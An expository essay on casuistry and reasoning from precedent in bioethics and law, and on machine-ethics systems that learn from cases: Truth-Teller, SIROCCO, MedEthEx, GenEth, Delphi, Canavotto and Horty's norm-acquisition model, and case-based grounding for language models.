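Toulmin thought the commissioners had rediscovered the method of the Jesuit casuists and the rabbinical scholars. Casuistry had been in disrepute since 1656–57, when Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* attacked Jesuits for making allowances too readily for rich or high-born penitents, and the word came to suggest clever excuses for bad behaviour. Toulmin accepted that Pascal had a point, but argued that when discretion is abused, it should be supervised better rather than replaced with rigid rules. He wanted moral thinking to develop as the common law of civil wrongs had, with judges extending it step by step to carelessness and later to some harms that were nobody's fault.

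In 1988 Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, who had been one of the commissioners, published *The Abuse of Casuistry*. *Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001) quotes their definition, in which casuists use paradigms and analogies to reach expert opinions about whether a moral obligation exists and how strict it is. Casuists express these opinions as rules that are general but not universal, because they hold with certainty only in typical circumstances. Jonsen and Toulmin compare a good moral argument to a rope with many strands. A chain of deductions, by contrast, fails if one link breaks. A casuist arguing for a right to health care, for instance, might appeal to its benefits, to equal opportunity and to the medical profession's history of serving the poor. Someone who rejects one of these may still accept the conclusion.

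### Working through a case

The 1988 book was mainly a history, but Jonsen set out a method for hospital use in a 1991 paper. The method has three parts, which he called morphology, taxonomy and kinetics. Tallmon describes a patient whose case can illustrate all three.

The man had a terminal heart condition, and a ventilator was keeping him alive. The breathing tube bothered him so much that he needed heavy sedation, and an earlier attempt to wean him off the machine had led to a cardiac arrest. His wife had to choose between prolonging his life under sedation and letting him live for a few days in which he could communicate with his family.

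Morphology means working out the structure of the case, which consists of its circumstances and the maxims that conflict in it. A maxim is a short rule such as "do no harm" or "relieve suffering whenever possible". To find the conflict, Jonsen goes through four topics he developed with the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* likens this to the history and physical examination that medical students learn to do for every patient.

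| Topic | Questions | The man on the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Medical indications | What can treatment achieve? | It can prolong his life but not cure him |
| Patient preferences | What does the patient want? Does he understand the choice? Is anyone coercing him? | He can't answer under sedation, so his wife has to judge what he would want |
| Quality of life | What would his life be like under each option? | Longer but incoherent, or a few days of contact with his family |
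| Context | How does the decision affect other people, and what does it cost? | His wife and son could talk to him again, but would lose him sooner |

The four topics suggest that the main conflict is between preserving the man's life and doing what he would have chosen.

Taxonomy means lining up similar cases, starting with the clearest. For decisions to stop life support, Jonsen starts with brain death, because nobody has a duty to treat a dead body, then moves to patients in a persistent vegetative state and patients with diminished mental capacity. People disagree more as the cases get further from the paradigm. The man on the ventilator is far from it because his incoherence comes from the sedation and he could talk without it. Permanent loss of mental life therefore could not justify stopping his treatment.

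A better paradigm for his case is a competent, well-informed patient whose refusal of treatment harms no one else. The important difference is that this man has not refused anything himself. His wife tried to work out his wishes by asking what he would say if he could speak. She concluded that he would choose to come off the ventilator, because "he's not really living, he's just existing".

Kinetics concerns how a judgement about the paradigm carries over to the new case. Jonsen compares this to a moving billiard ball striking a stationary one. We can see how circumstances affect the result by changing them one at a time, as HYPO did with its hypotheticals. If the man had once asked his doctors to keep him alive whatever happened, the comparison with a patient who refuses treatment would fail. It would weaken if the doctors expected him to breathe unaided within a week, because a patient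 might well accept a week of sedation in return for years of life. Jonsen relies on *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical judgement, rather than a formula to decide how much each change should count.

### One paradigm is often not enough

In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), the philosopher John Arras imagines a nursing home director who wants to do research on why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. The patients cannot give informed consent. The paradigm of unethical research is the experiments in which Nazi doctors chilled prisoners to study hypothermia.

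A casuist compares who the subjects are, what the researchers do to them, and where and when they do it. The director would film patients at meals in a regulated home, with their families' consent and an ethics committee's oversight, whereas the Nazi doctors carried out lethal experiments on prisoners in death camps. Arras suggests that the two cases may differ so much that the study is acceptable even without the patients' own consent.

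All of these differences favour the director, so they are good grounds for distinguishing the paradigm. But showing that the new case differs from a condemned one does not show that it is acceptable. Likewise, a defendant's failure to cite a useful precedent does not prove the plaintiff's case. The casuist also needs a clear example of acceptable research, such as filming healthy adults who have agreed to take part. The study then lies between the two paradigms, and the casuist must still decide whether a family's consent and a committee's oversight can make up for the consent the patients cannot give.

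### Agreeing on a narrow reason

According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, judges often agree in the way the commissioners did. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept an outcome and a narrow explanation for it but disagree about the deeper theory or have none. For example, people may agree on protecting an endangered species for different reasons. Some value nature for its own sake, some think the species helps to keep an ecosystem stable, and others think it might yield a medicine.

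Sunstein thinks this suits courts, whose members have many cases and little time, and must keep working together. They can also show respect by not attacking each other's deepest beliefs unless a case requires it. He quotes Justice Stephen Breyer's explanation of why the US Sentencing Commission drew on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme of punishments. Breyer said the members couldn't produce one because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

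People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or legislators agree that regulation should be "reasonable" and leave an agency to work out what that means. A list of values for an AI system can hide disagreement in the same way. Nearly everyone can accept that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but they may disagree about what it should do when an honest answer would hurt someone.

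In the reason model, a precedent settles more cases if the court gives a reason, but annotators may be no better than the commissioners at agreeing on reasons. Sunstein's distinction helps here, because annotators may need to agree only on narrow reasons. Two annotators can prefer a long correction to a short agreement "because it corrects the mistake", even if one thinks deception is wrong in itself and the other worries that false beliefs lead to bad decisions. This reason is enough to rule out the length model, which ignores whether a reply corrects the mistake. But the developer cannot tell from it where the two annotators will disagree. If a dying user takes comfort in a harmless false belief, for example, only one of them may want the chatbot to correct it. The developer would have to ask them about such a case directly.

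### Who chooses and describes the cases?

Some casuists write as if they could move from one case to the next without any principles. Arras objects that they need some standard of relevance to decide which cases belong together. *Methods in Bioethics* illustrates this with infants with anencephaly, who lack most of their brain and cannot survive for long. Some doctors proposed using them as organ donors for children with fatal heart defects. Supporters compared the infants to brain-dead patients, whose organs surgeons already transplanted. Opponents compared them to fetuses that cannot survive, and the National Commission had ruled out research that would shorten the lives of such fetuses.

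Each comparison is reasonable, but they lead to opposite answers. To choose between them, a casuist needs a view on what death is, what makes someone a person, and how far good consequences can justify using one human being to help another. HYPO and CATO avoid this problem only because their builders listed the relevant features beforehand.

Jonsen later accepted much of the criticism and gave a role to principles and maxims from theology, common law, tradition and ethical theory. Arras concludes that casuistry is a useful way of thinking but has to get its direction from values outside it. Tomlinson (1994) is harsher, arguing in *Casuistry in Medical Ethics* that the method achieves much less than its supporters suppose and shares some weaknesses of the approaches it was meant to replace.

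How a case is described can also determine the answer before anyone compares it with other cases. Arras describes one hospital patient twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his room and may infect other people, so the question seems to be whether the hospital may lock him in.

In the longer version, the hospital had promised him a television and a telephone, and he left the room to look for them when neither was connected. The room was very cold and the hospital was short of blankets. The nurses took away his clothes to stop him wandering, and a guard handcuffed him to the bed by his hands and feet. His doctor, who was pregnant and had no effective mask, had never seen or spoken to him. He regularly refused one of his drugs when staff gave it as a painful injection, but took it by drip. He cooperated more after he moved to a warmer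 room with a television and a telephone, although he later began pulling out his drips.

The risk of infection is the same in both versions, but the longer one raises the question of whether the hospital had caused some of the behaviour it wanted to restrain. Arras thinks the doctors and nurses alone would probably have given something like the short version. The annotators who train a reward model are similarly limited, since they often see only a short exchange and know little about the user. Asking them for reasons would not supply the missing facts.

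### Can people agree on a paradigm and be wrong?

A case can serve as a paradigm only if people agree about it, but people have agreed on many unjust things. *Methods in Bioethics* warns that if our intuitions come from unjust practices, casuistry will only refine our prejudices. Arras replies on the casuists' behalf that principles have not reliably protected us from prejudice either. Philosophers who believed in equal respect for everyone failed for centuries to apply it to women.

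He also points out that people can usually draw on a society's past decisions to criticize it. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a law against gay sex. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, reasoning from earlier decisions on contraception, abortion and the use of pornography at home. The Court adopted his conclusion in 2003. However, Blackmun also relied on a general principle of individual liberty, so his dissent is better evidence for combining cases with principles than for using cases alone.

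Another objection is that a divided society may share too few paradigms. In *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?*, Beresford argues that practical judgement requires attention to the goods at stake in a case as well as its details. He thinks studying the case is unlikely to bring people to agree if they disagree about those goods. In Arras's example of American health care, one person sees public programmes such as Medicare as evidence of a commitment to treat everyone according to need, and another sees them as grudging exceptions to a free market. Past practice supports both readings. Arras still thinks comparing cases can narrow disagreement, as it has on many questions about dying, though not on abortion.

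### Cases and principles together

The main rival to casuistry came from the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, relies on four principles, none of which automatically outranks the others: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A much-quoted chart in the book suggested that justification runs in one direction, from theories to principles to rules to judgements about cases.

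Arras shows what such a chart leaves out with the example of a doctor who lies to a patient to raise his spirits and perhaps help him recover. We could deduce that this was wrong from the principle that it is wrong to lie to patients, but the doctor can reply that she lied for the patient's good, which is also one of the principles. Autonomy now prevails in cases like this, at least in American medical ethics, but only after a long struggle, and the principle alone does not determine how much weight it should get.

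By the fourth edition, in 1994, Beauchamp and Childress had adopted reflective equilibrium, a method named by the philosopher John Rawls. People using it adjust their principles to fit their firmest judgements about cases, and their less certain judgements to fit the principles. Moderate casuists can accept this method too, so the two positions became similar. They still tend to differ on whether principles or judgements about cases are more certain. A casuist would point out that if a moral theory approved of the Nazi experiments, most people would reject the theory rather than change their judgement of the experiments.

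The philosopher David DeGrazia proposed making principles more specific by writing exceptions into them. A right to make one's own reproductive choices, for example, might have an exception for choices made in panic that would severely and permanently harm a child. Arras replies that deciding which exceptions to write still requires the difficult step of weighing the competing considerations. A court that narrows a precedent has to do the same weighing, but it also has to keep the new rule consistent with the old result.

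### Casuistry in practice

Many European hospitals hold moral case deliberations, in which staff discuss a real case of their own with a trained facilitator. Researchers have mostly evaluated these meetings by asking participants what they gained. Staff commonly report that they understand their colleagues better and see the problem from more points of view. These results are worthwhile, but they don't show whether the decisions improved. A test more relevant to value learners would be to give the same cases to several groups separately and measure how often they reach the same verdict, with and without paradigm cases for comparison.

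People without training may leave out the paradigms. Researchers who studied how a group of general practitioners in South Australia talked about moral problems found that the doctors practised a kind of homespun casuistry, telling stories and anecdotes but making little use of paradigm cases. A story can bring out the details of a problem, but without a clear case to compare it with, it gives little guidance on what to do. Professional philosophers are not always more systematic. Paulo (2019) finds reasoning from cases everywhere in ethics but thinks its proponents seem to lack a clear method.

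### Precedent without a court

A court may have to follow a precedent that it thinks is wrong. Casuists treat a case as a paradigm because they think its answer is right, and they can revise that opinion without asking a higher authority. Paradigms are therefore less likely to preserve a mistake that everyone has recognized. But they cannot settle a question for people who still disagree, which is one of the main things precedents do.

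Paradigms also have no official reason that stays fixed. In 1976, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided the case of Karen Quinlan, who was in a persistent vegetative state and on a mechanical respirator, and ethicists also treated the case as a moral paradigm. Nine years later, the same court considered the case of Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia and received food through a tube. If what mattered in Quinlan's case was the vegetative state or the respirator, doctors should have kept feeding Conroy. If it was the bleak prognosis and the doubtful balance of benefits and burdens, they could stop. *Methods in Bioethics* explains that Quinlan's case may first have stood for a patient's right to refuse treatment, and that later readers emphasized other features. In the reason model, by contrast, later courts can distinguish a precedent but can't replace its reason with one they find more useful.

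Toulmin's history of Roman law suggests that a community can do without stated reasons when it is small, shares ideas about fairness, and trusts its judges. He writes that early Rome met these conditions, and for about 300 years the priests who judged its disputes did not have to cite rules or give reasons. Rules became important when the number of cases grew and the city appointed junior judges, whom people trusted less. Law schools also needed rules to teach, and the empire needed to reconcile its laws with those of the peoples it governed. A company that employs thousands of annotators and serves millions of strangers is much more like the empire than the early city.

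Toulmin nevertheless warns against relying on rules alone. He recalls a television report about a disabled woman whose benefits did not cover her rent and food. She earned a little extra by running a telephone answering service from her bed. When the benefits office found out, it cut her payments and told her to repay some of what she had received. She later killed herself. The reporter said there should be a rule to prevent such things. Toulmin thought the office should have had discretion to waive the rules it already had.

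He also describes a compromise between discretion and binding precedent, in which American labour arbitrators consult earlier arbitrators' published decisions but do not have to follow them. A developer could treat annotators' judgements the same way, publishing decisions in difficult cases with narrow reasons and letting later reviewers depart from those decisions if they explain why.

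## Programs that learn or reason from ethics cases

Since the 1990s, researchers have also written programs that work from moral cases. The programs belong to machine ethics, a field that tries to make machines treat people acceptably. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 48 ethical machines. Some such systems apply rules that their designers wrote, some learn from examples, and some do both. The ones described here all rely on cases, but they take different things from them:

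| System | What people supply | What the system produces |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | The reasons and relationships in two dilemmas | A written comparison |
| SIROCCO | An ethics board's decisions, with links between facts and principles | Principles and past cases relevant to a new case |
| MedEthEx and GenEth | Scores for each option, and the right choice | An explicit rule |
| Delphi | 1.7 million moral judgements | A verdict on almost any action |
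| Canavotto and Horty's proposal | Decisions with reasons, as the need arises | A ranking of reasons that limits later decisions |

### Comparing two dilemmas about the truth

Kevin Ashley, who had built HYPO with Rissland, wrote Truth-Teller in the 1990s with Bruce McLaren, then a doctoral student at Pittsburgh. The program compares two dilemmas in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth. A person first encodes each dilemma as a network that records who is involved, how they are related, what the speaker could do, and the reasons for and against telling the truth.

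Suppose one car dealer is selling an unreliable car to a brother and another is selling one to a stranger. Truth-Teller matches the reasons the two cases share, such as the buyer's interest in knowing about the fault. It then looks for relationships and circumstances that make a shared reason stronger in one case. The first buyer is likely to trust the dealer more, so the first dealer has a stronger reason to be honest. Finally, the program selects the most important similarities and differences and describes them in English, without recommending what either dealer should do.

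The last two steps resemble what a casuist does with a paradigm case, except that neither dilemma needs an agreed answer. McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade 20 of the program's comparisons out of 10. The average scores were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.1 for sensitivity to context and 5.1 for sophistication. Two comparisons written by postgraduates averaged about 8 on each measure, although two of the program's comparisons scored higher than one of the postgraduates'. The ethicists graded the quality of the comparisons, so the scores don't show whether reading one helps anyone make a better decision.

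### Finding what an ethics board would cite

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, uses the published decisions of an ethics board run by the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The board applies the society's code of ethics to cases engineers bring to it and explains its decisions by citing provisions of the code and its earlier cases.

In one case, tenants sued the owner of their building to make him repair it. The owner's lawyer hired an engineer, who found structural defects, not mentioned in the lawsuit, that threatened the tenants' safety. The lawyer told the engineer to keep the defects confidential, and the engineer did so. One provision of the code protects clients' confidential information and another protects public safety. The board decided that the engineer had acted unethically, because safety came first.

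The code is too abstract for a program to apply by deduction. For example, "public safety" doesn't appear as a separate item in the facts of a case, and no definition covers everything that might endanger it. McLaren therefore used the board's decisions to show what each provision means. When the board applies a provision, it cites particular facts, such as an engineer learning of a danger and telling nobody. SIROCCO stores the link between those facts and the provision, along with the order in which the facts occurred. It also records when the board let one provision override another.

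The user rewrites a new case as a chronological list of facts in a restricted vocabulary. SIROCCO finds past cases with similar facts, then compares them with the new case in more detail, including who did what and when, to see which ones match. It uses the stored links to suggest provisions and precedents that an engineer should consider. Like Truth-Teller, it leaves the decision to the user.

McLaren tested SIROCCO on cases it had not seen by comparing its suggestions with the provisions and precedents that the board had cited. SIROCCO did significantly better than most of the alternatives, including a version of itself without the stored links between facts and provisions. The links helped, which is evidence that the board's reasons contain useful information that its verdicts lack. But people had to translate every case into the program's vocabulary, and SIROCCO had only a small advantage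 over the strongest program that searched the original text, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

### Learning a rule from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program that could find the principle behind ethicists' judgements and state it. According to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they took their approach from an early version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. They would generalize from judgements about a few cases, test the result on other cases, and repeat.

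The Andersons' first program of this kind, MedEthEx, dealt with one medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles apply: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The Andersons treat these as duties and score each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the fullest satisfaction.

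Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit give an example with two options and two duties in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. Option A scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while option B scores −1 and 2. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives a difference of 2 for preventing harm and −3 for respecting autonomy. A learned rule has one or more parts, each of which sets minimum values for these differences, and A is preferable if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one part.

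The program learns the rule by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules consistent with a set of examples. It begins with a rule that is too broad, such as "always try again", and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers any case where the ethicists would accept the refusal. If the narrower rule misses a case where the worker should try again, the program adds an alternative set of conditions.

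The rule that MedEthEx learned can be put like this:

Try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous AND (accepting it would cause some harm OR accepting it would lose a large benefit)

The Andersons derived it from four cases. Four cases like these would be enough:

| Treatment refused | Reason for refusing | Harm if refused | Benefit lost | Fully autonomous? | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
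| Antibiotic that would probably save the patient's life | Long-held religious belief | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
| Antibiotic that would prevent minor complications | Irrational fear of medicine | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth | Depression | None | Large | No | Try again |
| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a virus | False rumour about its safety | None | Some | No | Accept |

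The second and fourth cases differ only in harm, so harm must be what justifies trying again in the second. The third and fourth differ only in the size of the benefit. The first shows that neither harm nor benefit is enough to justify trying again if the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

There are only 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit have three levels each and autonomy has two. A fortiori reasoning from the four examples is enough to settle 16 of them. The first example settles all nine cases with a fully autonomous patient in favour of accepting the patient's decision, since none gives the worker a stronger reason to try again than that example does. The fourth settles two more in favour of accepting, and the second and third settle five in favour of trying again. The program's preference for general rules decides the remaining two cases, in which a patient whose decision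 is not fully autonomous would suffer harm but lose no benefit.

The Andersons reported that the rule gave the answers ethicists agree on in the 14 cases outside the training set. They thought nobody had stated the principle before. The National Commission wrote down its principles after its members had agreed on cases, and MedEthEx similarly derived its principle from cases, but automatically. But most of the ethical difficulty is in assigning the scores, because someone has to decide that a religious refusal is fully autonomous and that a frightened one isn't. A different decision would reverse the answer for the first patient.

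### GenEth and its test against ethicists

GenEth, the Andersons' later program, extends the method to other subjects. An ethicist enters a dilemma, the features that matter, the score of each option and the right choice. GenEth updates its rule after each case. If two cases have the same scores but opposite answers, no rule can fit both, and the ethicist has to correct a judgement, score the options more finely or add a feature that distinguishes the cases. Similarly, a court that distinguishes a precedent has to name the difference between the cases. The Andersons used GenEth to develop a principle for a small humanoid robot that helps elderly people, so the robot could choose among actions such as recharging itself and reminding someone to take medicine.

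To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 questions each, on driving, search and rescue, medical treatment and reminders to take medicine. The ethicists chose the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, about 88%. One of the five worked on the project. The Andersons had also written the questions about dilemmas whose relevant features they had already identified, so the test is little evidence of whether the program could handle a situation nobody had analysed.

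The Andersons argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. This restriction suits GenEth, which needs consistent judgements, but it excludes many of the cases where people most want guidance. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that refusing to let a machine act also has moral consequences. For example, keeping autonomous cars off the road would allow any accidents they might have prevented.

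Alcaraz and colleagues propose a method that tolerates inconsistent judgements by learning numerical weights instead of a strict rule. It also allows one fact to change the weight of another. In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is looking at it. The promise and your pleasure each count 2 for eating the cake. Your niece's hunger counts 3 and her pleasure counts 2 for giving it to her, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against. Eating wins 4 to 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels its weight, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1. Now giving wins 4 to 2. GenEth doesn't let one fact change the weight of another, because it treats every feature as the same type of consideration.

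The researchers tested the method on randomly generated cases, using sets of 5 to 100 considerations. They gave the program the right answers to 200 cases, and it adjusted its weights to match as many as possible. With 50 considerations, it then gave the right answer in roughly 90% to 95% of new cases, even when each training answer had a 40% chance of being replaced with a random one. With 100 considerations and no such errors, it was right more than 80% of the time. But giving every consideration the same weight also got 62% to 73% right, since the program already had information about which facts bore on which options. In a real application, experts would have to supply that information. The errors were also random, whereas real annotators may disagree systematically.

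### Training on 1.7 million judgements

Delphi uses no features. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021. They trained a language model, small by current standards, on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, mostly from existing datasets. A user could describe any action in ordinary English, and Delphi would reply with a phrase such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

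Human raters agreed with up to 92.1% of Delphi's answers, but with only 52.3% of those from GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, when it was given no examples. Delphi also handled many small changes of context well. For example, it labeled ignoring a phone call as rude but ignoring one during working hours as acceptable. CATO could have made this distinction only if an analyst had already listed working hours as a factor.

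After the release, members of the public quickly found wordings that changed Delphi's answers. Its answers condemned genocide but approved of committing it "if it makes everybody happy". The New York Times reported a test by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil, who asked Delphi whether to kill one person to save others. The answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100 and no for saving 101.

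The last answer violates the a fortiori rule. If saving 100 people is enough to justify the killing, saving 101 must be enough too. MedEthEx could not make this mistake, because its rule sets only minimum values, so strengthening the case for an action never counts against that action. Delphi's training did not require it to treat the number of lives as a scale. The genocide answer looks more like the length model's mistake, since phrases about making people happy probably appear mostly with harmless actions in the training data.

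The high accuracy is compatible with these failures because raters judged answers to questions much like those in the training data, which seldom combine a cheerful phrase with an atrocity. Bench-Capon's networks did well on ordinary benefit claims for a similar reason.

Jiang and colleagues reassessed Delphi in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They described it as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, which is a narrower aim than judging right and wrong. They found that it generalized better than ordinary language models without its training, but acknowledged that it had little awareness of other cultures and reproduced common social biases. They saw more promise in using it as one component of a larger system, and experimented with combining its judgements with explicit moral rules. Like the Andersons, they based their approach on Rawls, but the original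 Delphi had no principles to correct its judgements.

### Acquiring norms one decision at a time

In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed a way to combine readable rules with learning from examples. A machine would acquire norms as common-law courts do, from individual decisions that people make and explain. Horty's reason model would determine what those decisions require in later cases. In a summary in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), Canavotto describes the process as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. One possible application is a robot that looks after children.

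For such a robot, the procedure could work like this:

1. The robot describes the situation as a set of factors for and against an action.
2. It checks whether earlier decisions force an answer. If they do, it follows them and can cite the decision it relied on.
3. If they don't, it asks a parent, who decides and gives a reason. The decision must be consistent with the earlier ones.
4. The robot adds the decision and the reason to its case base.

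Suppose Emma asks for ice cream. She has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she has also thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. The robot has no precedents, so it asks her mother, Jo, who says yes because Emma folded her clothes. From then on, folding clothes outweighs throwing toys and inattention combined. If the only other factors are making the bed, which counts in Emma's favor, and interrupting the teacher, which counts against her, there are 64 possible comparisons between a set of factors for and a set against. Jo's decision settles 16 of them, or 8 if she gives no reason.

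Nobody has to foresee every situation or write a complete set of rules, and the parents answer questions only about situations that arise. Unlike a standard reward model, the robot can also detect when it has no answer. However, the first parent to decide a question binds the other. A legal system has higher courts to correct a bad precedent, but two parents have equal authority, so a working robot would need a rule that lets them overrule each other.

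Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, show that the results also depend on how much of a parent's reasoning the robot records. The next day Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream. Jo's decision about folded clothes doesn't cover this, so Jack may refuse. But suppose Jo had explained that Emma behaved well at home because she tidied her room, that she misbehaved at school because she was inattentive, and that behaving well at home matters more. Max also behaved well at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack would have to say yes.

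Leaving out the steps can also make a decision constrain later cases too much. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive, and Jo had concluded that she behaved well both at home and at school. Under a short record of the decision, folding clothes would outweigh inattention, so the robot would have to give ice cream to a child who folded her clothes and was inattentive but handed in no homework. The full record leaves that case open, because Jo never considered a child who had misbehaved at school.

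Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors have no authority in law. Analysts invented the ones in CATO to group related facts, and judges neither use nor acknowledge the hierarchy. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about trade-secret law, but they want a theory of reasoning with norms in general, and a family can agree to treat behaviour at home as a factor. However, reasoning through intermediate factors limits how later cases can be distinguished. Once Jo has ranked good behaviour at home above misbehaviour at school, Jack can't refuse Max by arguing that interrupting a teacher is worse than daydreaming, because both count as misbehaviour at school. He would need the family to recognize a more specific factor.

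So far the proposal is a formal model with worked examples. Canavotto and Horty have proved results about it but have not reported a trial with real parents or a working robot. GenEth's test was limited, but it did compare the program's answers with other people's.

Canavotto developed the model further in a longer study of inconsistent precedents (2025), which a robot may face when it learns from two parents. In a talk described in the University of Maryland's *Ilaria and Jeff at workshop in York* (2023), she proposed explaining a decision by showing how the basic facts support higher-level concepts, instead of citing a similar case. The robot could then tell Max that he gets ice cream because he behaved well at home, without mentioning Emma.

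Horty also helps lead a project in Vienna running from December 2024 to November 2028. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* describes the project's plan to combine language processing, logic and legal reasoning to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. The project also aims to build complex norms from simple decisions. Written traffic rules already name most of the relevant facts, whereas a robot childminder would have to decide for itself whether a child had tidied her room or just pushed everything under the bed.

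## Case repositories and precedents for language models

Canavotto and Horty's robot would need someone to describe every situation as a list of factors. Language models can work from ordinary text, so researchers have tried to steer them with cases written in plain English. The main alternative is a constitution, a document in which a developer sets out principles for a model's behaviour. Supporters of cases usually want to add them to a constitution rather than replace it.

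### One question about mobile games

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose building a collection of cases for one subject at a time. They began with legal advice and gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The games are free, and the company makes money from in-game purchases, advertising and selling users' data.

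Twenty legal experts from the United States and Britain discussed the questions in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of reply a chatbot might give: a warning that the question may break its content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice that cites particular laws, or a request for more information. The experts said which replies they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, they named five facts: where it operates, what data it collects, whether children play the games, how its terms of service are worded, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

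GPT-4 then rewrote the question to vary one of these facts. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in the last they share what they collect with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public correct any version that makes no sense. They also rate each kind of reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm someone else who asks the same question.

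HYPO also made new cases by moving an old one along a dimension, but each of its dimensions specifies which side a change favours. The workshop experts said which facts matter but not which reply each fact favours. If raters accept specific advice for a company whose advertisers share data, we can't infer whether they would accept it for a company whose advertisers collect none without asking them again.

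The three rewritten questions also differ from the original in more than one way. The owner asked about legal strategy in general, while the new versions ask about privacy, advertising rules and users' consent. If people prefer a specific answer to one of them, that may be because the question is narrower. Changing one fact at a time leaves most combinations untried. Three versions of each of the five facts make 15 new cases, but there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to combine them. The 15 cases can't show, for example, whether data sharing matters more when the players are children.

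Feng and colleagues do not report public ratings or test whether a repository improves a model's answers, leaving both to future work. Each entry in the repository consists of a question and a judgement about which replies are appropriate. The experts' explanations help to generate the cases but are not part of the entry. The proposal gives no way to tell when an old case does not apply. It mentions tools for recording raters' uncertainty and finding consensus, but gives no rule for what to do when raters still disagree.

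### Letting the chosen precedents vote

Two of the same researchers did test a way of using past decisions. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide the process into three steps:

1. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, finds the 15 past cases nearest to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of them as either a precedent or a case that doesn't apply.
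3. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the decision in the new case. If there is a tie, the nearest precedent decides.

One case is a Reddit comment that invites people to join a chat group for a game. Suppose a moderator looks at the 15 nearest comments and marks five of them, all invitations, as precedents. If the forum removed three of the five and kept two, the new comment is removed too.

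Chen and Zhang compared this method with written guidelines on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit forums, where the right answer was whatever the forum's moderators had actually done. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, where the right answer was the average rating from a particular group of users. Ninety-five people took part, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks. The table gives the method's advantage over guidelines in percentage points of accuracy:

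| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Forum about games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Forum about the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Forum for judging personal disputes | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Users who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Users who had been targets of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, although the result for people in the coronavirus forum rests on a single batch of ten comments. The task was to predict what a community does, and the precedents came from the same moderators or raters who supplied the right answers, whereas a forum's guidelines may describe its practice badly. A value learner has to make much the same kind of prediction, so the gains are encouraging, but they don't show that deciding by precedent is fairer.

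After reviewing the precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdict, which did not have to match the precedents they had selected. In four of the five groups, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on guidelines, and the improvement appeared only when the selected precedents were binding. In the forum for personal disputes, however, free verdicts beat the guidelines by 20 points, and binding precedents did not significantly improve on them. Chen and Zhang suspect this was partly because the forum's moderators tolerated doubtful comments.

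The second step is the closest the method comes to distinguishing. Chen and Zhang's instructions treat a past case as inapplicable if it differs so much that the argument for its result would no longer hold. But the record doesn't include that argument, so the annotator has to guess what it was. The instructions given to GPT-4 Turbo were looser and counted a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. Both versions produce a label without a reason, so the next annotator can't tell which difference mattered.

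It is also unclear how much selecting precedents adds. A simpler method would skip this step and take the most common decision among all 15 retrieved cases. Chen and Zhang plot that method's accuracy for comparison but report no statistical test of whether selecting precedents does better.

When the chosen precedents conflict, the method counts them equally, whatever their date and whoever decided them. On the toxicity scale, past ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 produce a rating of 1, although their average is 2.8. The method also never leaves a case open. If the annotator rejects all 15 retrieved cases as inapplicable, the method still follows the nearest one. A developer could instead send such cases to a person, as Canavotto and Horty's robot would.

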